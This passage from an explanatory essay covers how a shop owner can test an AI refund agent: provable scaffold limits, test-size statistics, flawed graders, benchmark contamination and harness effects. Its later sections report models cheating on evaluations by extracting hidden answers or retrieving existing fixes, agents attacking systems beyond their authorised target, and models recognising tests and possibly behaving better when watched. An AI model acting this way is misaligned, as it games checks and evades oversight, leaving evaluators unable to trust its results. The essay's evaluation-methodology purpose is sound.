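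*FCP* (Shashank, 2026) sorts an agent's rules by how much they depend on the model. A rule is "enforced" if the scaffold upholds it whatever the model proposes, "delegated" if it holds only as long as the model's proposals obey it, and "broken" if it can fail even when they do.

The test case was a returns assistant for an online shop, with eleven rules, nine of them checkable. A plain scaffold, which carried out whatever the model proposed, delegated all nine, and the first attack an automatic solver found was a $406 refund on the first turn. A guarded scaffold of 91 lines enforced eight. The ninth was part of a contradiction that Shashank had planted. When a customer asked for a human, the assistant had to hand over at once but also ask first whether the customer needed anything else.

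Three Claude models then played the assistant in 18 runs, and the guard never had to block a proposal. So ordinary tests with these models would have revealed little about whether the guard worked. Shashank also put one bug in each of eight copies of the guarded scaffold, and six of the bugs had no visible effect as long as the model followed the rules. A proof is most useful for faults like these, which might first show up when a fraudster manipulates the model.

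For the refund agent, the owner can ask for a proof of these requirements, provided that the shop's records are correct:

- No call pays more than $100.
- The scaffold never refunds an order twice.
- Refunds go only to the customer who placed the order.
- The scaffold pays nothing on a request that arrives after the 30-day deadline.
- The scaffold pays nothing after it receives a stop command. (Whether anyone would send the command in time is a question for drills.)

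She cannot get a proof of these:

- Every customer who got a refund deserved it. The scaffold can check the amount and the date, but not whether the lamp was broken.
- The agent pays every refund that the shop owes. The scaffold can refuse a bad proposal, but it can't make the model put forward a good one.
- The agent tells customers the truth. Ng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, cite the case of Air Canada, which a tribunal held responsible for a refund policy that its chatbot had made up. No payment tool was necessary for that mistake.

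A longer policy may have gaps between its rules, even if each rule is precise. *Tether* (2026) describes a verifier that checks for such gaps. The user names a bad state, such as an order with two refunds. The verifier then tries either to prove that no sequence of actions the policy permits can reach that state, or to find a sequence that does.

Sankar and colleagues give some idea of how much the provable rules cover. They used simulated customer-service tasks in retail, air travel and telecoms, and formalised only the parts of each written policy that a check on tool calls can enforce. The check reduced the number of forbidden calls carried out by agents built on five fairly small Qwen models from at least 33 to zero. But when the agents received an explanation for each refusal, an AI judge that compared their actions with the full written policy still flagged 6.5% of the conversations,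 down from 9.7%. An audit found that some of these flags were mistaken, so 6.5% is a rough figure, but it suggests that many violations lie outside the provable rules.

The check had little effect on how many tasks the agents completed. With explanations, they completed 70.9%, against 72.7% without the check, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports a slight gain on retail tasks with a similar system, from 86.3% to 87.4%.

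### Would enforced limits have prevented past failures?

Ng and colleagues collected 52 publicly reported incidents involving AI agents and language models, from March 2016 to January 2026. They judged whether working controls around the model could have stopped each one.

| Judgement | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Controls would have fully prevented it | 40 | 77% |
| Controls would have partly mitigated it | 11 | 21% |
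| Controls would not have addressed it | 1 | 2% |

The one exception was CICERO, Meta's AI for the board game Diplomacy, where they considered the problem to be mainly the system's own goals.

These figures do not mean that proofs would have prevented 40 incidents. The controls include permission checks and sandboxes, but also filters that try to recognise harmful text and sometimes make mistakes. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that these filters can be fragile in the same way as a model's training.

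The judgements are also counterfactual. The coders knew how each incident had happened, and it is much easier to think of a control that would have stopped a known failure than to have it in place beforehand. They also assumed that the control would have worked, but controls can be set up wrongly. In one disputed case in the paper, press reports blamed an Amazon coding agent for a 13-hour disruption, while Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls.

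Ng and colleagues were arguing for more controls of this kind, which gave them a reason to judge generously, and the paper doesn't report how often independent coders agreed. Their sample is skewed towards English-language reports and contains only failures, so it can't show how often similar controls fail or block useful work. They describe the survey as evidence of "a recurring architectural pattern rather than causal proof", which seems about right. Even if a stricter coder rejected ten of the 40 judgements, controls would still have prevented more than half of the incidents, but 77% is not the chance that a limit will prevent the next one.

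### What a proved limit does for the decision

Suppose the agent pays a forbidden refund in a share p of its 1,000 weekly requests. If each request leads to at most one payment and no payment exceeds $100, the expected loss is at most 1,000 × p × $100 a week. At an error rate of 1 in 100, ten times the owner's target, that is $1,000 a week. Without the $100 cap, she couldn't calculate a maximum expected loss from the error rate, because a single mistake could cost any amount. She could also add a daily cap on total payments, which is about as easy to prove and would limit the damage from a fault that affects every request.

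The proof rules out some of the errors counted in p, such as refunds on late requests, so the owner should test the agent with the limits switched on. But p still includes refunds for undamaged lamps, and she has to run test cases and count the errors to find out how often the agent pays those.

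## How many tests support how strong a claim

Before running any tests, the owner should write down the readiness claim she wants them to support. The claim needs five parts: the agent version, the population of cases, the error, the rate and the confidence. Hers could read:

*Version 3.2 of the refund agent, with the scaffold's limits switched on, pays a refund that the October policy forbids in fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the requests that customers send through the shop's website, at 95% confidence.*

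If the person writing the claim leaves part of it open, she may later fill it in to suit the results. For example, if the policy doesn't settle whether a scratched table counts as damaged, someone keen to launch can decide that it does after the agent has paid for one, which removes the error from the count. In the claim, "version 3.2" covers the agent's instructions, tools and scaffold as well as the model.

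The mix of cases in a test set can differ from the mix in real use, so *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) recommends estimating how often each kind of case will occur in real use and re-weighting the test results to match. Suppose the shop has 1,000 test cases about late requests, on which the agent made no errors, and 1,000 about damaged items, on which it made 10. The overall error rate is 0.5%. But if 90% of real requests concern damaged items, the better estimate is 0.9 × 1%, or 0.9%. Re-weighting can't estimate the error rate for a kind of request missing from the test set.

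### What a test without errors supports

Suppose the agent pays a forbidden refund with probability p on each case, and the cases are independent, meaning that the result of one reveals nothing about the next. The chance of no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the owner can rule out every p for which this chance is below 5%. The largest p she can't rule out satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so the bound is

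p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

The approximation works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p, and −ln(0.05) is close to 3. For 300 cases without an error, the bound is 0.99%, so the owner can claim an error rate below about 1 in 100, but she needs to claim a rate ten times lower.

The table shows how many cases she needs for different claims, and how long the shop would take to receive that many requests. The larger numbers are rounded.

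| Error rate below (95% confidence) | Cases if no errors allowed | Cases if one error allowed | Cases if two errors allowed | Time to receive the cases in the first column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 628 | 2 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,740 | 6,290 | 3 weeks |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,400 | 63,000 | 30 weeks |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.7 million | 6.3 million | 58 years |

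Raising the confidence level takes fewer extra tests than claiming a much lower failure rate. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that about 4,600 clean cases support a rate below 1 in 1,000 at 99% confidence, about 1,600 more than the owner would need at 95%. Claiming a rate below 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence would instead take about 27,000 more.

A test that allows no errors will often reject a good agent. An agent with a true error rate of 1 in 10,000, one-tenth of the owner's limit, has a 26% chance of making at least one error in 2,995 cases. If the owner plans for 4,740 cases and allows one error, the chance of rejecting that agent falls to 8%. The closer the agent's true rate is to the limit, the more cases she needs to tell the two apart, as *CORE-RL* (2026) notes in its method for testing AI controllers.

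The cost of the test depends mostly on the price of each run. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) reports spending $227 on 7,605 test runs of fairly simple agents, or about 3 cents each, but estimates $5 to $15 per run for a complex task with a frontier model. Testing 2,995 cases would therefore cost between $90 and $45,000. Refund requests are short, so the shop's bill is probably near the lower end. At the upper end, the test would cost more than the shop would lose to forbidden refunds in eight years at the target rate.

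Even a successful test doesn't guarantee a week without errors. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) warns against treating a per-action error limit as a limit for a whole period. With an error rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, the refund agent would have a 63% chance of paying at least one forbidden refund in a week.

### Testing where the error can happen

The owner can run far fewer tests by leaving out cases where the error is impossible. If the scaffold prevents overpayments, the agent can pay a forbidden refund only on a request it should refuse. Suppose 10% of requests should be refused, and the scaffold already blocks half of those because they are late. The error is then possible in only 5% of requests. An overall error rate of 1 in 1,000 corresponds to 1 in 50 among these, and 149 tests on them without an error are enough to support that rate.

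*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) gives the general rule for combining proofs with tests. If a proof covers all but a share w of cases, the required number of tests falls by a factor of 1/w.

The weakness is the assumption that 5% of requests are risky, because that share could rise quickly if fraudsters hear that the shop has an agent. If it rose to 20%, an error rate of 1 in 50 among risky requests would mean 1 in 250 overall. A random sample of 2,995 past requests has the same weakness, because only about 150 of them would be risky. If the owner can run 2,995 cases, she should consider using only requests that the agent should refuse and the scaffold won't block. If the agent made no errors on them, the result would support an error rate below 1 in 1,000 however common such requests become.

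### The limit for critical software

The same arithmetic is a serious problem for aircraft. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must be at most one in a billion. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours on average before failing, so testers who ran 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure, and one failure is too few for a reliable estimate.

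They conclude that nobody can establish such a rate by testing, but their argument does not rule out testing the refund agent. They call anything above one failure per thousand hours "low reliability". The shop averages about six requests an hour over a full week, so even at its target rate the agent would make about six errors per thousand hours. They also show that testing becomes much more practical for a system that, like the refund agent, receives few inputs and can process test inputs faster than real ones arrive.

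Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reach a similar limit in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* using Bayesian statistics, which start from a prior belief about the failure rate and update it with test results. For someone who starts with no knowledge of the failure rate, a system that has run for t hours without failure has a 50:50 chance of running another t hours without one. For the refund agent, 3,000 clean cases would give roughly even odds that the next three weeks of requests will have no errors.

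In Littlewood and Strigini's formula, earlier evidence acts much like extra hours of failure-free testing, so a stronger prior belief can in principle reduce the testing needed. If the owner had earlier evidence equivalent to 1,000 clean cases, she would need about 2,000 new ones instead of 3,000. But she would have to justify the figure of 1,000. The vendor may have a good record at other shops, but those shops have different policies and customers, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing measure of how similar two software products are.

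A developer's record also provides only limited support for a claim about its next product. If n earlier products all met their targets and nothing else is known, the probability that the next one will too is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 86% after five successes. Littlewood and Strigini find that a good record combined with a long clean test justifies more confidence than either alone, though not dramatically more. A thousand hours of testing can support a median time to failure of a million hours only if one essentially believed that figure before testing.

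The two returned to the paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and found its basic message still valid. They complained that people often cite it for a fixed limit they never proposed, such as 1 failure in 10,000 uses. How strong a claim testers can support depends on the system, the evidence and the budget. By then, cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so more of the doubt was about whether the test harness was correct.

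### Repeated runs are not new cases

Running 300 test cases ten times each provides less evidence than running 3,000 different cases. The repeats provide some information, because the agent may handle the same message differently each time. But recognising one forged photo ten times is little evidence that the agent will recognise a different one.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two sources of uncertainty. For M cases with N runs each, the variance of the average success rate is

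(variance between cases + average variance within a case) / M.

Running each case more times makes its estimated success rate more precise, which reduces the variance within cases. It doesn't reduce the variance between cases, because the extra runs provide no information about cases outside the test set.

Their formula leads to a simple estimate of how many independent cases the runs are worth. Let r be the correlation between runs of the same case. It is 0 if they are no more alike than runs of different cases, and 1 if every run of a case gives the same result. The effective sample size is then

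M × N / (1 + (N − 1) × r).

For 300 cases with 10 runs each and r = 0.5, this gives 3,000/5.5, or the equivalent of about 545 independent runs. Repeating the same cases more times could not raise that number above 600. If the owner treated 3,000 clean runs as independent, she would claim an error rate below 1 in 1,000. With 545 independent runs, she could only claim a rate below about 1 in 180.

The formula is only a rough guide, because it describes the precision of an average and works less well for rare errors. The owner also can't estimate r from a test that finds no errors, because all the results are the same. If certain tricks fool the agent every time and nothing else does, r is close to 1 and the 3,000 runs provide little more evidence than 300 would.

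A safer method is to count a case as an error if any of its ten runs fails. If all 300 cases pass by this standard, the owner can claim an error rate below about 1%, whatever r is. Using the same 3,000 runs on 3,000 different requests would be better, if she can get that many. Three thousand rewordings of 100 template messages would not be a substitute, because rewordings of one template also tend to succeed or fail together.

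### Succeeding every time

Repeating a test shows whether the agent handles the same request the same way each time. A common measure is pass^k, the probability that all of k attempts at a task succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with a probability of 95%, then pass^8 is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. Another measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, so it rises as k grows. Pass@k suits a programmer who can pick the best of several drafts, but not a shop whose agent issues refunds, because the shop can't take back the refunds from failed attempts.

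To estimate pass^k, testers run each task n times, with n at least k, and count the successes c. The estimate for that task is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all n runs. With 9 successes in 10 runs, the estimate of pass^2 is 36/45, or 80%. The testers then average the estimates over the tasks.

The average success rate alone doesn't determine pass^k. An agent that always succeeds on 95% of the tasks and always fails on the rest also has an average of 95%, but its pass^8 is 95% instead of 66%. If the shop's owner can recognise the 5% of requests that always fail, she could send them to a clerk, but she can't do that with failures that occur at random.

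Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, tested a strong agent built on GPT-5 on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. The agent solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts (pass@10), but only about 36% in all ten (pass^10). To find out why agents are inconsistent, they removed the randomness from the model's choice of words. This made two smaller models more consistent but made a third one worse.

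Clearer instructions helped more. When the researchers rewrote the tasks to spell out what counted as success, pass^3 for the GPT-5 agent rose from 45% to 58%. They based the new instructions on the benchmark's scoring rules, so real users may see a smaller gain. Still, the result suggests that the owner should clarify the refund policy before she blames the model.

### Capability and reliability

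The next model may not solve the problem. Rabanser, Narayanan and colleagues, who found the small reliability gains described earlier, tested models released from early 2024 to mid-2026. They ran each task five times, reworded instructions, injected technical faults and changed the format of the tools. One of their two benchmarks simulates customer service, including refunds.

One study measured consistency separately from success. If an agent succeeds in a share p of the runs of a task, its consistency score for that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that succeeds in all five of five runs scores 1, and so does an agent that fails all five, but an agent that succeeds in four scores 0.36. On this measure, recent models did not reliably improve across both benchmarks, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Many models handled technical faults well but did worse when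 the same instruction was reworded. Tests of an agent that handles complaints should therefore include many ways of phrasing a complaint.

Newer models judged more accurately how likely they were to be right, and the most recent ones broke far fewer rules. The most common violation across all models was an incorrect charge or refund, which is close to the error the owner is worried about.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge most of the study's limits, which include using only two benchmarks, one scaffold for each, and an AI judge for violations. The customer service benchmark was also small, because errors in the original tasks left only 26 usable ones. If an agent broke no rules on those 26, we could say with 95% confidence only that it would break one on at most 11% of similar tasks. The study is useful for comparing models, but it can't show that any of them meets a target of 1 in 1,000.

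### Pass, fail or inconclusive

Test results often fall between clear success and clear failure, so Bhardwaj uses three verdicts. The tester sets a minimum success rate and computes a 95% confidence interval, a range of success rates compatible with the results. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the minimum and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the test is inconclusive.

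In his example, the minimum is 85% and the agent succeeds in 45 of 50 runs. Its observed rate of 90% is above the minimum, but the interval runs from about 79% to 96%, so the verdict is inconclusive. It is still inconclusive after 90 successes in 100 runs. With 180 successes in 200 runs, the lower end of the interval is just above 85%, and the agent passes.

The same approach works for the owner's limit of 1 in 1,000. With 2,995 cases and 95% confidence in each direction, the agent would pass with no forbidden refunds and fail with seven or more. One to six would be inconclusive, and she would have to keep the agent off unsupervised work until she had better evidence.

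Bhardwaj's 200 runs all repeat one scenario, so a pass covers only that scenario, not refund requests in general. For a set of scenarios, he requires every one to pass and corrects for the number of tests. Without that correction, 50 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, would have a 92% chance of at least one false alarm.

### Common errors

Many reports give the observed rate without a bound. An error rate of 0% supports only a claim that the true rate is below about 10% if it comes from 30 cases, but below about 0.1% if it comes from 3,000. Milletarì and Kundu complain that benchmark reports often present a single best score with no measure of uncertainty. The usual plus-or-minus formula gives a margin of zero whenever there are no errors, because it multiplies a constant by √(p/n), where p is the observed rate and n is the number of cases.

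A second error is to stop when the results look good. Suppose the owner plans 2,995 cases with no errors allowed, but the agent makes one. She then sees in the table that 4,740 cases would be enough with one error, so she extends the test to 4,740 and finds no more errors. An agent with a true error rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing each plan on its own. If the owner is willing to switch from the first plan to the second, that chance rises to about 7.6%, and each further extension adds to it.

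She can avoid this by choosing the number of cases and allowed errors beforehand, or by using a method designed for repeated checks. Bhardwaj uses a sequential test, which compares after each run how likely the results so far would be for an acceptable agent and for an unacceptable one, and stops once the ratio crosses a boundary set in advance. To tell a 90% success rate from an 80% one, this needs about 54 runs on average by his formula, roughly half as many as a fixed plan. (His worked example gives 52 and 34, depending on which rate is true, but the second figure doesn't follow from the formula.)

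*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes an upper bound on the probability that the next session will contain a kind of failure not seen before. The bound stays valid however often testers check it. In experiments with 538 categories of failure, it was tighter than two bounds based on an older method, including one that is valid only at a sample size fixed in advance. The bound would help the owner decide whether to keep looking for new kinds of fraud, though someone still has to decide when two failures are of the same kind.

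The third error is to use the test cases to improve the agent and then count those cases as evidence. If the agent fails case 1,700, the owner will want to change its instructions and run the set again. A second run without failures shows that the agent now handles that case, but the instructions may work better on those 2,995 cases than on new ones. The change may also have introduced a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad repair can increase the failure rate by any amount, and that the only apparent way to gain confidence in a repair is to run the repaired system for a long time without failures. The owner can keep the old cases for checking later changes, but she needs 2,995 new ones to support the claim.

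Trying many versions on one test set also raises the chance that one passes by luck. If ten versions all had a true error rate of 1 in 1,000 and their results were independent, there would be a 40% chance that at least one passed. The owner should use one set of cases to choose a version and test it on another set that nobody has used.

Repairs also help less over time, because testers tend to find the most frequent faults first. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a military-style command and control system whose developers repaired a fault after each failure. To reach an estimated mean time to failure of 289 time units, they had to test for 22 times that long, and to reach 1,054 units, they had to test for 70 times that long. The owner should therefore expect her first few repairs to help a lot, and the rarer frauds to take far more testing to find.

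## Checking that the test results mean what they seem to

Suppose the refund agent handles 2,995 cases without an error, which is enough to support the owner's claim that it makes errors in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases. That conclusion assumes that the grader noticed every forbidden refund, that the agent couldn't look up the answers, that the test used the same scaffold as the shop, and that the agent behaved as it would with real customers. If one of these assumptions is false, running more cases of the same kind usually won't reveal it.

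### The grader

The grader is the part of the test harness that decides whether the agent made an error. It can be a program, a person or another AI model. If it misses 20% of forbidden refunds, an agent with a true error rate of p will have a measured rate of 0.8p. A clean test then supports the claim that 0.8p is below 1 in 1,000, which means only that p is below 1 in 800. A grader that misses a share m of the errors raises an upper bound of b to b/(1 − m). To restore the bound of 1 in 1,000, the owner would need about 3,744 clean cases.

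She can estimate the miss rate by giving the grader refunds she already knows are forbidden. If it catches 80 out of 100, the true miss rate could still be as high as 28% at 95% confidence, which weakens the bound to about 1 in 720. Each of the two estimates has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the combined bound is guaranteed only 90% confidence. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. If the grader never recognises a certain kind of forged photo, a million cases it marks clean provide no evidence about that kind of fraud.

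If the grader wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 correct decisions, a perfect agent has a 95% chance of failing a test of about 3,000 decisions that allows no errors. A clerk should therefore check every flagged error. The clerk should also check a random sample of the passes, because checking only the flagged errors can lower the error count but can't find errors the grader missed.

A grader can be flawed even after experts have reviewed it. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects, and its grader runs hidden tests on the model's code. Three experts reviewed each problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers re-examined 138 problems that one of its models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of those problems, or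 about 16% of the whole set. Most often, the tests required a detail that was missing from the problem description. In one case, the tests required a function named "get_annotation", so a correct solution that used any other name failed.

OpenAI had selected problems that models often failed, so it was likely to find tests that were too strict. Tests that are too lenient are more likely to turn up in problems that models pass. Ng and colleagues cite a study in which 7.8% of the solutions accepted on SWE-bench Verified failed when researchers ran more of the developers' own tests.

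OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but retracted the advice in July 2026 after a similar audit. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports an independent audit of the whole set, which found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. The two estimates are compatible because a task with lenient tests counts as broken but is easy to pass.

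The two reviews in OpenAI's audit differed most on these lenient tests. The engineers considered them the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the AI agents put the figure at 4.1%. Lenient tests are also the flaw that should worry the refund agent's owner most, because they hide errors. Frontier models now pass 80.3% of the public tasks. If 30% of those tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

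For the refund test, two clerks could decide independently whether the policy allows each refund before the agent sees the case. The grader can then compare their decisions with the payment record. If the clerks disagree, the owner should clarify the policy. Dropping the disputed cases would be quicker, but then her claim wouldn't cover similar requests.

### The test cases

Even perfect grading doesn't show whether the agent worked out an answer or already knew it. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about SWE-bench Verified, for up to 15 turns per problem. For some problems, each model could reproduce the original solution or exact details of the problem's text. Gemini 3 Flash could do this when given only the problem's identification number. OpenAI concluded that all three models had been trained on some of the problems, and it stopped reporting scores on the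 benchmark.

An agent can also look up the answer during the test. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, reports a study of SWE-bench Pro by Cursor, a coding-tool company. In 63% of its successes, Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the existing fix from the project's history or the web. When Cursor blocked both sources, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, so it could apparently solve about three-quarters of the tasks where it had retrieved the fix without doing so. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because of such copying, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

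A refund test built from last year's requests may let the agent find the original decisions. The agent can look up orders, and the order record may show that a clerk refused the refund on 12 March. The owner should restore the database to its state when the customer wrote, and avoid giving the test cases to the vendor, who might train the next version on them.

### The scaffold

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules an agent has to discover by playing. In September 2026, its creators tested GPT-6 Astra in two set-ups on the same day. They call both set-ups harnesses, but the two differ in their scaffold, specifically in what the model can remember. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between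 requests and summarises long conversations.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and costs for several levels of reasoning effort, including these:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |

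Astra did much better in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness with maximum effort. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Turning on the same kind of memory features raised that model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's runs show the same effect.

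Comparing scores across harnesses can be very misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a widely repeated comparison, which TNW itself had published, used scores from two different harnesses. Astra's 99.9% came from the Provider Adapter, and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% came from the Standard harness. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%.

The Standard harness is useful for comparing models under equal conditions, but a deployer deciding whether an agent is ready should test it in the scaffold it will run in. Neither the Standard score nor the Provider Adapter score is evidence about refunds. The Provider Adapter score is more relevant if the shop's scaffold preserves the model's reasoning and summarises long conversations, while the Standard score may be closer if the shop uses generic software that works with any vendor's model.

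Small differences between the test set-up and live use can hide errors. If each test case starts a new conversation but the live agent handles 200 customers in one long conversation, the test can't show whether the agent confuses one customer's order with another's.

### Cheating during the test

METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than it had with any other public model in the same scaffold. It counted as cheating any attempt to exploit a bug in the test environment or to use a strategy that the task disallowed. For example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The result depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts:

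- As failures, they gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.
- Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.
- As successes, they gave more than 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. It instead used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, to judge that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

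The refund agent could cheat by finding the file that contains the clerks' decisions. The owner should decide before the test to count any case where it does this as a failure. Such a case doesn't show what the agent would have done without the file, but leaving it out could make the test easier overall, because agents may well cheat most on the hardest cases. When METR left out the cheating attempts, it had no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

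METR believes that prompts and task wording also influence how often a model cheats, so the owner should test with the instructions the live agent will receive. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. METR might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to avoid detection.

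### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it by showing 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asking which were which. It scored them by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three closed-source families, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model scored highest.

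These figures have several weaknesses. The transcripts of real use came from public collections, which may differ from what a vendor's customers send. All the models rated transcripts written by Claude models as more like real use than those written by other models, so the choice of transcripts affects the scores. The method also assumes that the models answer honestly.

Recognising a test when asked is also different from thinking about it unprompted. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. But it brought up being tested without prompting in 2.3% of tests, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. So even if her agent's reasoning never mentions a test, the owner can't conclude that the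 agent was unaware of one.

The problem has already affected judgements about the newest models. After agents in an OpenAI evaluation attacked the real systems of the company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. This difference may overstate the improvement, because Astra mentioned being evaluated much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, according to Transformer, a news publication about AI. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests of Astra were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, meaning whether its aims match what its developers intend. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that an absence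 of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

Researchers disagree about how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites experiments in which altering a model's internal representation of being tested changed its willingness to comply with harmful requests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites a study in which adding or removing statements about being tested in the reasoning of open-weight models had at most a small effect on their answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that might explain the disagreement: recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities, and a model can have one without the other.

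Suppose, pessimistically, that the refund agent recognises a fraction a of the test cases and makes no errors on those, but makes errors at its live rate p on the rest. Errors then appear in the test at a rate of (1 − a)p, just as if the grader had missed a fraction a of them. If the agent recognised 45.5% of the cases, 2,995 clean results would support only the claim that its live error rate is below 1 in 545. If it recognised 90%, the limit would rise to 1 in 100, and if it recognised all of them, the results would set no limit on the live error rate. The 45.5% comes from quite different tests, so it only illustrates the size of the effect.

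For a refund agent, the true effect is probably smaller. A forged photo good enough to fool the agent in a live request will often fool it in a test too, even if the agent knows it is being tested. Knowing about the test matters more where the agent has a choice, such as whether to check the delivery date. An agent could also behave worse in a test because it has worked out that its actions have no real consequences.

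The owner can make the test harder to recognise by using real past requests and removing clues such as order numbers that begin with "TEST". She can also mix test transcripts with real ones and ask the model to tell them apart. Li and colleagues argue that a model that can't do this when asked is unlikely to do it unprompted. This assumes that the model answers honestly. Better still, she could let the agent draft decisions on live requests while clerks decide what to pay. Live requests contain fewer clues, although the agent may behave differently if it knows that a clerk checks its work.

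### The records

Many of these checks depend on what the test harness stored. If it kept only "pass" for each case, the owner can't regrade the results when she discovers a new kind of forgery.

Solozobov (2026), in *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence*, proposes a measure of whether the stored evidence is enough to reconstruct the decision that a claim depends on. He calls this reconstructability and divides it into eight properties:

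- what the agent did
- what permission it had
- what the monitor saw (a monitor is a person or program that watches the agent for suspicious actions)
- which version of the policy applied
- which agent, step or person was responsible
- whether someone could rerun the decision under different conditions
- whether the evidence is sufficient for the specific claim
- whether there are signs that the agent recognised the test.

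Each property has a list of required items, and its score is the share of those items that the records contain and link to the decision. For example, the permission property requires the requested action, the verdict, the rule applied and the authority behind it. If the shop's log has only the first two, the score is 0.5. The overall score is the lowest score for any property the claim depends on, rather than an average, which would hide a gap in one property. The owner's claim is about the October policy, so if the log contains nothing about which policy applied, the overall score is 0, however complete the rest is.

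The software that Solozobov released is simpler. It makes twelve checks, gives each a score of 1, 0.5 or 0, and averages them. He applied it to four records of agent runs:

| Record | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Public record of a coding session | 0.458 | Insufficient |
| Public record of web research | 0.458 | Insufficient |
| Log from Inspect, a widely used test harness | 0.667 | Conditional |
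| Artificial record with detailed evidence | 0.833 | Conditional |

The two public records have the same score but different gaps. The coding record doesn't identify a grader or monitor, while the web research record lacks complete messages and tool calls. None of the four records met the software's conditions for rerunning a decision.

He also made two artificial records of the same customer-billing exchange, both marked as successful. The basic record scored 0.542, and the software blocked it. The other added the exact model version, details of the grader, and a named monitor with its scores. It scored 0.667 and passed.

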